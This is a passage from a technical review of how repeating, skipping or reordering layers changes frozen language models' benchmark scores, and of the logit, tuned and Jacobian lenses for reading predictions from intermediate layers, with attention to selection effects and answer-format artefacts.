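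That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores favour those two places in almost any model, whether or not repeating the blocks there helps. One score adds a bonus for blocks that follow layers with much larger updates, which favours the region just after the first few layers. The other rewards large updates, which the last layers of most models produce. Panuganti checked the predictions by actually repeating blocks in three of the nine models.

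The reasoning test behind several of these results is also small. Every score Panuganti reports on it is a multiple of one seventeenth, which implies that it has 17 questions. Mistral 7B's rise from 29.4% to 70.6% would then be a rise from 5 correct answers to 12. In Phi-4, a 40-layer model, repeating layers 6 to 10 and repeating a late block each raised the reasoning score by 5.88 percentage points, or one question. The Qwen2.5-Coder result also fits 17 questions, as a rise from 13 correct answers to 16.

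Panuganti then ran six models on 250 questions: 100 from GSM8K and 150 on causes, logic and dates.

| Model | Intact | With repeated block | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

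Panuganti infers from this that repetition helps small models and hurts those with 7 billion parameters or more. With 250 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.2 points, so most of these changes are too small to support such a rule. TinyLlama's gain is the exception, but its starting score is close to what guessing would give, since guessing on the yes-or-no and five-option questions alone would score 14%. The scoring was also lenient, counting an answer as correct if the expected text appeared anywhere in the output, so a model could gain by writing more or naming several options.

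Mistral 7B's score rose by seven questions out of 17 on one test and fell by 14 out of 250 on the other. Panuganti suggests that repetition strengthens reasoning but disturbs broader skills such as following instructions. However, the longer test consists almost entirely of reasoning questions. Repeating a second block, from layer 17, also raised Mistral's score on the shorter test by five questions. When two distant blocks both raise a low score, the cause is more likely to be something about the test than a single circuit in the model.

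### How large a gain selection can produce

A 36-layer model has 666 blocks of consecutive layers that could be repeated, ranging from 36 single layers to one block of all 36. Suppose that repeating a block only changed at random which questions the model answered correctly. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of the 666 would still be expected to score about 3.1 standard errors above the mean.

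For a model that answers half the questions correctly, this gives the following gains for the best block when no block has any real effect:

| Questions in the test | Standard error (points) | Expected lead of the best block (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12.1 | 38 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 22 |
| 250 | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

These figures are upper estimates. Every block is tested on the same questions, so only changed answers can make the score differ from the intact model's. If a typical repeat changes a fifth of the answers, the standard error on 50 questions is $\sqrt{0.2/50}$, or 6.3 points, and if it changes a tenth, 4.5 points. Overlapping blocks also have similar effects, and many blocks have no chance of scoring best because repeating them severely damages the model. If the 666 blocks were equivalent to only 50 independent attempts, the expected best result would drop from 3.1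 standard errors to about 2.2. On 50 questions with a fifth of the answers changed, that would still produce a gain of 14 points by chance alone.

The Qwen3 4B sweep tested the model with each block repeated in turn, using 16 maths questions, such as finding the cube root of a 13-digit number, and 16 social scenes in which the model had to rate how strongly someone felt four emotions. Maths answers earned partial credit for correct digits. The combined score is the sum of the two averages. The intact model scored 1.054, repeating layer 21 gave 1.179, and repeating the best block gave 1.202. The gain from repeating layer 21, 0.125, is equal to full marks on two more maths questions.

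If each repeat randomly moved the score on every question up or down by 0.15, the standard error of the combined score would be about 0.053, and the best of 666 independent blocks would gain about 0.16. The actual best gained 0.148. Of 35 single-layer repeats, 14 beat the intact model, fewer than the half expected from random changes. The uncertainty here comes from having so few questions. Austin's Nerdy Things saw no need for repeated trials because the model gave identical answers in five runs, but this only rules out randomness in the model.

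The winning block is itself a reason for doubt, because it runs from layer 14 to the last layer, 35, and the same post describes layers from 30 onwards as producing garbage when repeated. A real refinement step would be unlikely to include those layers.

Selecting the best-scoring block inflates the peak of such a map much more than its broad outline, which depends on hundreds of blocks. In Qwen3 8B, Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they repeated or skipped blocks that included layers from both before and after layer 6. They found a second boundary at layer 25, after which skipping layers did little harm. The same two boundaries appeared when they compared the token probabilities associated with each layer. In Qwen3 4B, which also has 36 layers, the productive region ran from about layer 5 to about layer 27. The two sweeps used different questions and different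 kinds of scoring, so their agreement is good evidence that the middle of these models differs from the ends.

The gain at layers 18–22 is the highest in the sweep, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Westerhoff and colleagues present the sweep as preliminary evidence from one model and one benchmark. They later found that altered layer sequences chosen using MMLU-Pro tended to fit the position of the correct answer in the list of options. The same problem could affect which block scores best in a sweep.

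### Tests on new questions

Westerhoff and colleagues also ran an experiment that removes most of the selection effect. For six models and five levels of maths problems, they took the 20 altered layer sequences that solved the most training questions, picked the one that did best on 250 validation questions, and tested it on 500 new ones. The sequences could skip layers as well as repeat them, so the experiment did not test repetition alone.

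In Qwen3 32B the chosen sequence did clearly better than the intact model, by about 10 points at the second level, but mainly because it answered before a 50-token limit cut it off. In the other five models it won only four of 25 comparisons and tied one. Qwen3 8B is typical:

| Difficulty | Intact Qwen3 8B | Chosen sequence on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 44.2% |
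| 3 | 35.6% | 37.1% |
| 4 | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| 5 (hardest) | 9.4% | 10.1% |

Repeating a block of layers chosen for its results on hundreds of questions mostly lowered the score slightly on the next 500. This suggests that good blocks to repeat aren't a stable feature of these models. Some blocks may still help with other tasks, and the result doesn't cover choosing a different sequence of layers for each question.

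Ng's leaderboard result may also have been a fair test. His method uses short sets of maths and emotion questions, the same ones that Austin's Nerdy Things borrowed, to find blocks to repeat. If he chose the seven layers that way, the leaderboard's six benchmarks played no part in the choice, and gains on five of them would be stronger evidence than any of the small sweeps. A benchmark gain can still come from a change in how a model presents its answers, and nobody appears to have rerun the comparison to check for this.

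### The Devstral replication

The largest reported gain is too big for selection to explain. According to *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral 24B had these effects on three tests of 50 questions each:

| Test | Intact | Layers 12–14 repeated | Extra correct answers | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 22% | 76% | 27 | 6.4 |
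| GSM8K, strict scoring | 48% | 64% | 8 | 1.6 |
| MBPP, writing short programs | 72% | 78% | 3 | 0.7 |

The last column treats the two scores as independent, which is cautious when both runs use the same questions. Selection could easily produce the gains on GSM8K and MBPP, but it could not produce a lead of 6.4 standard errors on the logic questions, even as the best of 666. Repeating those layers must have changed how Devstral handles these questions.

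Repeating layers may not have changed the model's reasoning. The logic questions describe the order of several objects and offer a list of statements, one of which is true. With five objects, guessing would score 20%, so the intact model's 22% is barely above chance. That is strange for a model that solves almost half of the GSM8K maths problems and nearly three-quarters of the programming tasks. Either Devstral is unusually bad at this kind of logic, or it often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program accepted.

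For example, suppose the intact model could already solve 76% of the questions but stated its answer in the required form only 29% of the time, giving it a score of 22%. If repeating the layers made it use the required form every time, its score would rise to 76% with no improvement in reasoning. Strict scoring on GSM8K also rejects correct numbers in the wrong format. No published evidence shows that this happened, but Westerhoff and colleagues found that format repair explained some similar gains in Qwen models.

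The raw outputs would show whether repetition improved the model's choice of answer or only the format. If most of the intact model's failures contain the right statement in the wrong form, or stop before reaching an answer, the gain is in format. Another test, which needs no generated answers, is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. If the intact model still scores about 22% on that measure and the altered one about 76%, repetition has improved the choice of answer.

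Some readers of the post proposed that later training, such as fine-tuning, had damaged Devstral's reasoning, and that running the layers twice helped by disrupting the mechanism responsible. If so, the improvement would be real but would not come from a second round of reasoning. Other disturbances of the same layers, such as skipping one or adding noise, should then sometimes help too. The noise control that Lys and colleagues used would be an easy way to check this.

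### Reasoning circuits and refinement

Supporters of reasoning circuits rely heavily on the sharp boundaries of the blocks that help when repeated. In Devstral, according to the post, shifting the repeated block by a single layer removes the gain or turns it into a loss. Blocks 12–14 and 13–15 share two of their three layers, so if each layer contributed a little refinement, the shifted block should keep much of the benefit, whereas a circuit with a definite first and last step could lose all of it.

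Noise also produces sharp boundaries. If a block ranks first partly by chance, its neighbours will usually score lower because chance did not raise their scores as much. On a 17-question test, a difference of two or three answers is enough to make one block look like a circuit and the next look harmful. Sharp boundaries are therefore evidence for circuits only when they appear again on new questions.

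The Devstral post also contains evidence against its own claim that the block is indivisible. Running layers in the order 13-13-14-14-15-15-16 supposedly turned the model into a maths specialist, yet this order repeats individual layers rather than the whole block. Another reader suggested that several circuits of different lengths share the same layers. Repeating three layers would then run one circuit twice in full and parts of others twice, which could happen to improve the model. This explanation is more believable than a single self-contained reasoning unit, since each layer does many jobs, but it is harder to test because it is compatible with almost any block boundary.

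The explanations do make different predictions for a block that someone chooses on one set of questions and then tests on another:

| Explanation | Gain on new questions | Gain when scoring ignores format | Gain after shifting the block by one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Answer format | Remains | Disappears | Could go either way |
| Extra refinement | Remains | Remains | Mostly remains |
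| Reasoning circuit | Remains | Remains | Mostly disappears |

A convincing test would need far more than 50 questions. If repetition changes a tenth of the answers, detecting a gain of three percentage points at three standard errors takes about 1,000 questions. The test should count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. It should also try repeating other middle blocks of the same length, since a benefit from almost any of them would point to refinement or to a general effect on how the model writes. If the circuit explanation is correct, skipping the chosen block should hurt the tasks that repeating it improves more than it hurts unrelated tasks of similar difficulty.

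The small gains from repeating layers in Gemma 2 fit the refinement explanation better than the circuit explanation, because they required averaging and were weak across several kinds of question. Models trained with repeated layers from the start can benefit much more from extra passes, but their layers have been trained to take their own output as input. In ordinary frozen models, no large gain from repetition has yet been confirmed by a test that uses new questions and checks answer format.

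## Choosing a different layer sequence for each question

A block of layers that helps on one question may hurt on another, which could be why sequences chosen on hundreds of questions helped so little on new ones. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, proposed giving each question its own layer sequence instead. They treat the layers of a frozen model as a library of functions that can run in many combinations. In a sequel also called *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) call such a sequence a program-of-layers and train a small network, the router, to predict one from the question alone.

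A program divides the layers into short segments and skips, keeps or repeats each one. In a six-layer model, skipping layer 2 and repeating layers 4 and 5 gives 1-3-4-5-4-5-6. Li and colleagues searched for the best sequence for each question in DART-Math, a set of maths problems with five levels of difficulty. With these sequences, Qwen3 8B solved 92.4% of the easiest problems, compared with 42.3% in the normal order. They conclude that the normal order uses only a small part of a model's capacity for reasoning. However, the search had access to the correct answers.

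### How the search works

There are far too many sequences to try them all. Both papers use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of edited sequences and spends more trials on promising branches. Each trial has four steps:

1. Start from the normal order and move down the tree, choosing the sequence with the highest selection score at each branch.
2. Add an edit, which skips or repeats a block of one to four neighbouring layers.
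3. Run the edited model on the question and compare its answer with the answer key. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Add the reward, and one visit, to every sequence on the path back to the root.

In the 2025 version, the search makes 200 trials per question. The selection score of a sequence $N$ is

$$\frac{R(N)}{v(N)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln V}{v(N)}} - \lambda\frac{|\pi_N|}{D}$$

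Here $R(N)$ is the total reward from $N$ and the sequences below it, $v(N)$ is the number of visits to $N$, and $V$ is the number of trials so far. The first term favours sequences that have worked, and the second favours those with few visits. The last term penalises length, where $|\pi_N|$ is the number of layers the sequence runs and $D$ is the number in the intact model.

The length penalty is severe. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5, so in a 36-layer model, skipping four layers adds 0.56 to the score. Suppose that after 20 trials, the search has visited two sequences four times each. One runs 36 layers and gave the right answer once, while the other runs 32 layers and never did. With $c = \sqrt{2}$, their scores are −3.53 and −3.22, so the search continues with the sequence that has always failed. The search therefore visits short sequences much more often than long ones.

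Westerhoff and colleagues rebuilt the search from the two papers, which leave many details open, and later compared it with the code that Li's team released. A 36-layer model has 138 blocks of one to four layers, with at least two possible edits for each, so there are at least 276 possible first edits and only 200 trials. To leave some trials for combinations of edits, they limited the number of branches at each point to about $2\sqrt{v}$. The released code instead uses nearly all its trials on sequences that begin with the same edit. Its deepest sequence for a typical question has nine edits, compared with three in the rebuilt search.

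### What the reproduction confirmed

Westerhoff's team tested six models, four of them from the original study, on 2,000 questions per level. They ran every search three times. In all six models, skipping helped, repeating helped more, and combining the two helped most, as Li and colleagues had reported. Whether skipping or repeating helps more may depend on the type of question, though, since skipping alone beat repeating alone in every model on the multiple-choice science questions of the 2025 study.

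In five of the six models, most questions that the search solved had a successful sequence shorter than the normal one, and harder questions needed repeated layers more often. The length penalty makes the search more likely to find short sequences, but it doesn't affect whether they work.

The original study's claim about segment length held up less well. It reported that 57.7% of segments in successful sequences were single layers. The figure was 21–38% in five models with the rebuilt search, and 70–81% in the four models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested with the released code. The released code probably gives higher figures because it allows edits of several layers only as the first edit, which would make the preference for single layers more a result of the search than of the models.

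### How much guessing can explain

The search counts a question as solved if any of its sequences gives the correct answer. On a question with ten options, 50 independent random guesses include the correct one with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995$$

A model that answered at random would therefore appear to solve 99.5% of such questions. With four options, 20 guesses are enough for 99.7%. Many edited versions of one model give the same answer, so their guesses are not independent, and the search needs more trials to reach the same rates.

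The 2025 results look very much like guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-way science questions, six Llama 3 and OLMoE models scored between 24.8% and 76.0% with their layers in the normal order. With a searched sequence for each question, all six scored exactly 95.8%, or 479 of 500. A model that starts at chance and one that starts at 76% should differ in hidden knowledge, so we would expect their scores to differ if the search were uncovering it. We would expect identical scores if the search ran through the answer options until it reached the right one, and if no answer would be marked correct for a few of the questions.

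Maths problems with open answers are harder to guess, but a model doesn't guess among all numbers. If its edited versions spread their answers over plausible values and each has a 2% chance of being right, 200 independent attempts would include a correct answer 98% of the time. A fair test would give the intact model as many random samples as the search has trials. The published comparisons with sampling use only five attempts:

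| DART-Math level | Intact Qwen3 8B | Best of five samples | Best of the router's five sequences | Search with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 48.2% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 53.8% | 58.5% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 35.6% | 42.2% | 48.3% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 28.2% | 35.2% | 36.7% | 72.3% |
| 5 (hardest) | 9.4% | 13.0% | 17.3% | 46.7% |

These figures come from Westerhoff and colleagues, who call the last column an upper bound because it uses the answer key. The third and fourth columns also depend on the key, since a question counts as solved if any of the five attempts is right. But they allow the same number of attempts, so the difference between them, at most 6.5 points, is better evidence that changing the layers helps.

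### Sequences that follow the answer's position

An edited model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without using its content. If a layer sequence makes the model always answer C, the search will record it as a correction for every question with answer C that the intact model gets wrong. With ten such sequences, one for each letter, the search would find a correct answer to every question on a ten-option test.

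Westerhoff and colleagues checked for this in Qwen3 8B by moving the answer options of MMLU-Pro questions to different letters. The intact model's accuracy barely changed, but the layer sequences that had corrected its errors now scored below it. This means that many of the corrections had depended on which letter the right answer had. A router trained on these sequences proposed the same five for every question, and three of them each gave a single letter nearly every time. The intact model's answer plus four fixed letters did just as well as the answers from the router's five sequences.

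The 2026 paper's comparison of the router with ShortGPT's method of deleting layers gives a similar reason for caution. Deletion reduced Llama 3.2 3B's score on simple arithmetic word problems from 78.4% to 2.3%, yet improved its score in 12 of 13 MMLU-Pro subjects. These gains more likely come from a change in how the model picks answer letters than from greater knowledge of subjects such as philosophy or chemistry.

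### A small menu of sequences

A short list of layer sequences works for many questions, which would be unlikely if each question needed its own computation. Westerhoff's team ranked sequences by how many training and validation questions they solved, then ran the top 100 on new maths questions. Together, these sequences solved 71% of the new questions, compared with 28% for the normal order alone. The list was chosen using other questions, so its success can't come from fitting sequences to the ones it was tested on.

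This control doesn't remove the advantage of having 100 attempts. When only five sequences from the list were compared with five random samples, the sequences averaged 43% and the samples 37%, and the sequences scored higher in every model at every level. Editing layers therefore seems a somewhat better source of varied answers than random sampling. No single edit solved clearly more questions than the normal order, except in Qwen3 32B, where many normal answers ran into a length limit. Each edit solved some questions that the normal order got wrong but failed on others that it got right.

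### Undoing one edit

Successful corrections are also fragile. Westerhoff and colleagues took sequences in which two or more edits had corrected a wrong answer, and restored one edited segment to normal. This made the answer wrong again in 45% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was lowest in Qwen3 32B and highest in Qwen1.5-MoE, and in most models it hardly varied with the difficulty of the question.

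The true rate may be higher, because the estimate includes only restored sequences that the search had already tried. The search runs more trials below edits that have succeeded, so the remaining edit in these sequences is more likely to work by itself.

The menu is evidence that middle layers are not fully interchangeable, because its best sequences edit different blocks and each helps with different questions. If the layers were fully interchangeable, only the number skipped or repeated would matter. Fragility is less direct evidence, since undoing an edit changes the number of layers as well as which ones are used. Moving the edit to a neighbouring block of the same length would test the choice of layers alone.

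Neither result rules out a shared representation. The intact model gets these questions wrong and an edited version gets them right, so many of them may be close calls, where a small change in the residual stream can change the answer. In support of this, wrong answers close to the correct one were about 1.5 times as likely to be corrected as unrelated wrong answers. The differences between middle layers can be small enough to keep the average score steady and still change individual answers.

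### Predicting a sequence without the answer

A sequence is useful only if it can be chosen before the answer is known, so a router makes the choice. The router has about 2.1 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the size of the models it controls. A separate frozen model turns the question into vectors, and the router combines these with a learned vector for each layer. For each layer, it then predicts whether a new segment starts there and whether to skip, keep or repeat that segment. Segments have at most four layers, and a repeated segment runs twice. The router is trained on successful sequences from the search.

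The router ranks several complete sequences, so its first choice can be tested without the answer key. Li and colleagues report that this choice beat the normal order in all four of their models at every level. In Qwen3 8B, the gain at level 2 was 12.1 points.

In the reproduction's main experiments, the router's first choice was the normal order for every test question, in all six models and all three runs, even though the normal order made up only 2–7% of its training examples. This happened because successful sequences edit different places. If five training sequences for similar questions each repeat a different layer, each of those layers is left unchanged in four of the five. The most likely prediction for each layer is therefore "keep", and together these predictions produce the normal order, which none of the five examples used.

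Penalising this outcome didn't help. The strongest reweighting made the router depart from the normal order on 62% of Qwen3 8B's easiest questions, where it corrected four wrong answers and made 102 correct ones wrong. The router's top five sequences beat five samples in most cases, but they also came from a small set. No router proposed more than 24 different sequences across 500 test questions.

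### Repairing the answer format

Westerhoff and colleagues also ran the released search and router with the original prompt, on a close reconstruction of the original test questions. This time the router did depart from the normal order for most questions. One cause is that the released search starts every question from the same random seed, so it tries the same edits first each time. In one test on Qwen3 8B, a single sequence was among the successful ones for 60.7% of questions. With a separate seed for each question, the most common successful sequence appeared for 0.9% of questions.

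The router then improved two models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and only on questions where the intact model had given no usable answer. The prompt includes an instruction to put the answer in a box, with the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. On the reproduction's own questions, Qwen3 8B copied the placeholder 44% of the time. Qwen2.5 3B usually wrote out its reasoning until it reached the 50-token limit, without boxing an answer. Changing the layers sometimes disrupted these behaviors. Using one fixed sequence for all questions of a level did this more effectively than the router.

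Adding a worked example to the prompt, "What is 1+1?" with a boxed 2, fixed most of the problem without changing any layers. With this prompt, neither the router nor the fixed sequence improved any of the four models. The example alone also took Qwen3 8B past the router's published scores:

| Level | Intact, original prompt (published) | Router's first choice (published) | Intact, with worked example (reproduction) |
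|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4% | 61.0% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 30.6% | 42.7% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 21.3% | 32.9% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 16.0% | 21.8% |

Format repair doesn't account for all the published gains. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen1.5-MoE rarely failed to box an answer, yet Li and colleagues report improvements in both. Llama's gains are small, about five questions out of 141 at level 1. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the router raised the level 2 score from 25.5% to 36.8%, a gain too large to attribute to the small test set. The reproduction's router did not improve this model, but the worked example brought its score to 35.0%.

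## How predictions are read from intermediate layers

Suppose a six-layer model runs only layers 1, 2 and 3 and then applies the unembedding. The output is both the prediction of a shortened model and a readout of the intact model's residual stream after layer 3. Researchers use such readouts to study how a prediction develops across layers, and engineers use them to stop early and save computation.

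### Skipping every later layer

The logit lens treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one. In the notation used so far, the stream that leaves layer $i$ is $x_{i+1}$, so the readout after layer $i$ is

$$\text{LogitLens}_i = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(x_{i+1})\right)$$

If the model skips layers $i+1$ to $L$ instead, the final state $x_{L+1}$ equals $x_{i+1}$, and the model computes exactly the same expression. The intact model computes

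$$\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(x_{i+1} + \sum_{j=i+1}^{L} f_j(x_j)\Big)\right)$$

and the lens sets the sum to zero. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, describe the method in these terms, as an assumption that the remaining layers contribute nothing.

Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer is a severe skip because it always leaves out the last layer. Removing that layer alone nearly doubled the perplexity of Llama 2 7B. A poor readout may therefore be due to the missing last layer rather than a lack of information in the residual stream.

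The sum also explains why the readout can be informative. Every update reaches the same unembedding, so if layer 12 adds 2 to the score of "Paris" (before normalisation), that 2 stays in the final total without any later layer having to act on it. Later layers can outweigh or cancel it only by adding updates of their own.

Ordinary training doesn't require an intermediate state to be readable. Wang, Wei and Li (2026) point out in *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks* that the training loss depends only on the final output, so the error of the intermediate readouts need not shrink from layer to layer. A layer may write part of a calculation for another layer to finish, or it may write a complete answer in a form that the unembedding decodes incorrectly.

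### A two-number example

In a simple example, a model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words. Its unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "car". Normalisation only rescales the scores here, so we can leave it out.

| State | Vector | cat | dog | car | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 | dog |
| After an update of (0.9, −0.1) | (1.5, 0.7) | 1.5 | 0.7 | −1.5 | cat |
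| The same state, rotated by 90 degrees | (−0.7, 1.5) | −0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | dog |
| The rotated state after a learned map | (1.5, 0.7) | 1.5 | 0.7 | −1.5 | cat |

In the first two rows, the lens correctly shows the prediction changing from "dog" to "cat" after a later update. In the third row, the model has already computed "cat" but stores the result rotated, and a later layer will rotate it back, so the lens wrongly gives "dog". A map that turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_2, -x_1)$ undoes the rotation and recovers "cat".

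A layer can rotate the residual stream sharply only by adding a large update to it. To turn (−0.7, 1.5) back into (1.5, 0.7), a layer has to add (2.2, −0.8), which is 1.4 times as long as the state. Weight decay discourages updates of that size. But 30 layers could make the same turn in steps of 3 degrees, each with an update only about 5% as long as the state. We should therefore expect neighbouring layers to store information in nearly the same form, while layers far apart may differ a good deal.

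### GPT-2 and the models that came after it

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post. According to Belrose and colleagues, the post showed that readouts from successive layers of GPT-2 converge fairly steadily on the final prediction. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, early predictions were often wrong but sensible. After the words "model with 175", for instance, some layers gave "million", the final layer gave a comma, and the text continued with "billion". The readouts therefore converge on the model's output, which may differ from the word that comes next in the text.

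Another of nostalgebraist's examples was a sentence that repeated an earlier phrase ending in "plasma". The model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. The readout alone can't show whether attention copied the word into the stream late or the word was there earlier in a form that the lens couldn't decode.

The method did not work well on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave implausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model (OPT 125M), all open models from 2021 and 2022. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often the input token. For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried skipping the later layers but keeping the last one, so that a six-layer model would run layers 1-2-3-6. This only partly worked.

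Even plausible readouts can be biased, favouring some tokens on average over many texts. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probabilities over all positions and measured the KL divergence between the lens's average and the model's. In GPT-Neo 2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, was 0.0068 bits.

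### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected the logit lens in two steps. First they added a constant vector $b_i$ to stand in for the average total update of the skipped layers, much as mean ablation does for a single layer. Then they added a matrix $A_i$ to correct for changes in how the stream stores information:

$$\text{TunedLens}_i(x) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_i x + b_i)\right)$$

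According to the *Tuned Lens* documentation, a learned map is needed because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers. The map's matrix can undo a rotation or a stretch, and its constant can undo a shift.

Training leaves the model frozen and fits $A_i$ and $b_i$ for each layer separately. It minimises the average of $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_i)$ over a sample of text, where $P$ is the model's final distribution and $Q_i$ is the lens's distribution at layer $i$. The map starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained on about 66 million tokens, in 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, which took under an hour on one eight-GPU machine. They used the model's own predictions as the target instead of the true next tokens, so that training wouldn't reward the lens for learning facts the model doesn't use.

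The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. It was also much less biased, and it worked on models where the logit lens had failed, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

Belrose and colleagues also trained a map on one layer of Pythia 12B and used it on another, which bears directly on whether layers share a representation. Between nearby layers, this raised the loss only modestly. The increase was larger when the statistics of the two layers' states were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Many small rotations would produce this kind of gradual drift. However, two entries with very high variance appeared abruptly in the state vector around layer 4, and maps trained after that point transferred worse to earlier layers than maps trained before it did to later ones.

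A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Its KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

To check whether the lens uses the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream whose removal most changed the lens's output. They then removed each direction from the model's own state, by setting that component to its average, and ran the later layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the components along the ten most important directions with values from another text and compared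 the changes in the lens's and the model's outputs. The changes agreed more closely in later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

### The Jacobian lens

Instead of fitting a map to the model's predictions, one can calculate how later layers would carry a small change in the stream forward. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this at Anthropic, mainly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the state at position $t$, they compute its effect on the final state at the same position and at every later position $t'$, then average over positions and prompts:

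$$J_i = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{i,\,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this matrix before the usual readout:

$$\text{J-lens}_i(x) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_i x)\right)$$

Within a single position, the derivative is the product of the factors $(I + J_c)$ that carried an error through the later layers in the earlier calculation. The logit lens is equivalent to setting every layer Jacobian $J_c$ to zero, which leaves only the identity. In the two-number example, the derivative of the layer that rotates the state back is exactly the missing rotation, so the J-lens recovers "cat" without fitting.

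Averaging the derivative over many texts matters as much as the derivative itself, because it is meant to remove effects that depend on a particular prompt. In a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a change along the "Dallas" direction may well alter the probability of "Austin". Over a thousand unrelated texts, that link mostly disappears, but the direction's tendency to make the model write "Dallas" at some point remains. Because the J-lens also covers later positions, its top words are those the state makes the model more likely to use now or later, not a forecast of the next token.

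Gurnee and colleagues computed $J_i$ from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, though a lens computed from only ten sequences also outperformed the other two lenses in their tests. Their standard version for Sonnet 4.5 stops the derivative at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

The three lenses were tested on six sets of prompts in which the model should compute an intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. A lens scored well if it ranked that concept near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for questions that combine two facts and substantial for arithmetic with several operations.

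This test assumes that the model reaches its answer through the expected steps, so the researchers also intervened on the model directly. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much (in KL divergence) as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. In models of three sizes, swapping one concept for another also changed the answer more often with the J-lens.

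The ranking reverses when the lenses are used to predict the next token. The tuned lens agreed best with the model's output at every depth. The J-lens agreed least, and through most of the network it was further from the output than the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this difference from the output an advantage, because they built the J-lens to expose intermediate steps.

### Reading an answer or predicting it

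A learned map can add information that the state doesn't yet contain. If the layer after the early state (0.6, 0.8) adds (0.9, −0.1) on every text, a tuned lens would learn $b = (0.9, -0.1)$ and read "cat" one layer early. That reading would match the model's output, but the early state itself favors "dog". The J-lens would still read "dog", because the derivative of a constant update is zero.

Gurnee and colleagues found something very similar in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity. Once they removed $b_i$, its readouts became almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens in these layers therefore comes from $b_i$, which is the same for every text. They conclude that the tuned lens does not depend on the input in these layers, but strictly this is true only of the improvement.

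In later layers, the tuned lens's matrix can also anticipate the model's output. On one question, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. On two of the six sets of prompts, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the intermediate concepts. At the positions tested in those sets, the next token was a full stop or a line break, which the tuned lens had learned to predict.

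The causal tests by Belrose and colleagues don't rule out this kind of anticipation. Suppose a tuned lens has learned to turn "Dallas" into "Austin" for questions about state capitals, but the model computes the capital only ten layers later. Erasing the "Dallas" direction would change the lens's output and the model's in the same way. The lens would pass because the direction does cause the model's answer, even though it doesn't yet represent "Austin" at the layer where the lens reads it.

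Which behaviour counts as an error depends on what the lens is used for. Curth and colleagues wanted to know how close each state was to one from which the answer could be read directly, not what it would become after further processing, so they chose the logit lens. Someone who wants the best available guess at the output would choose the tuned lens.

### Testing readouts by editing the stream

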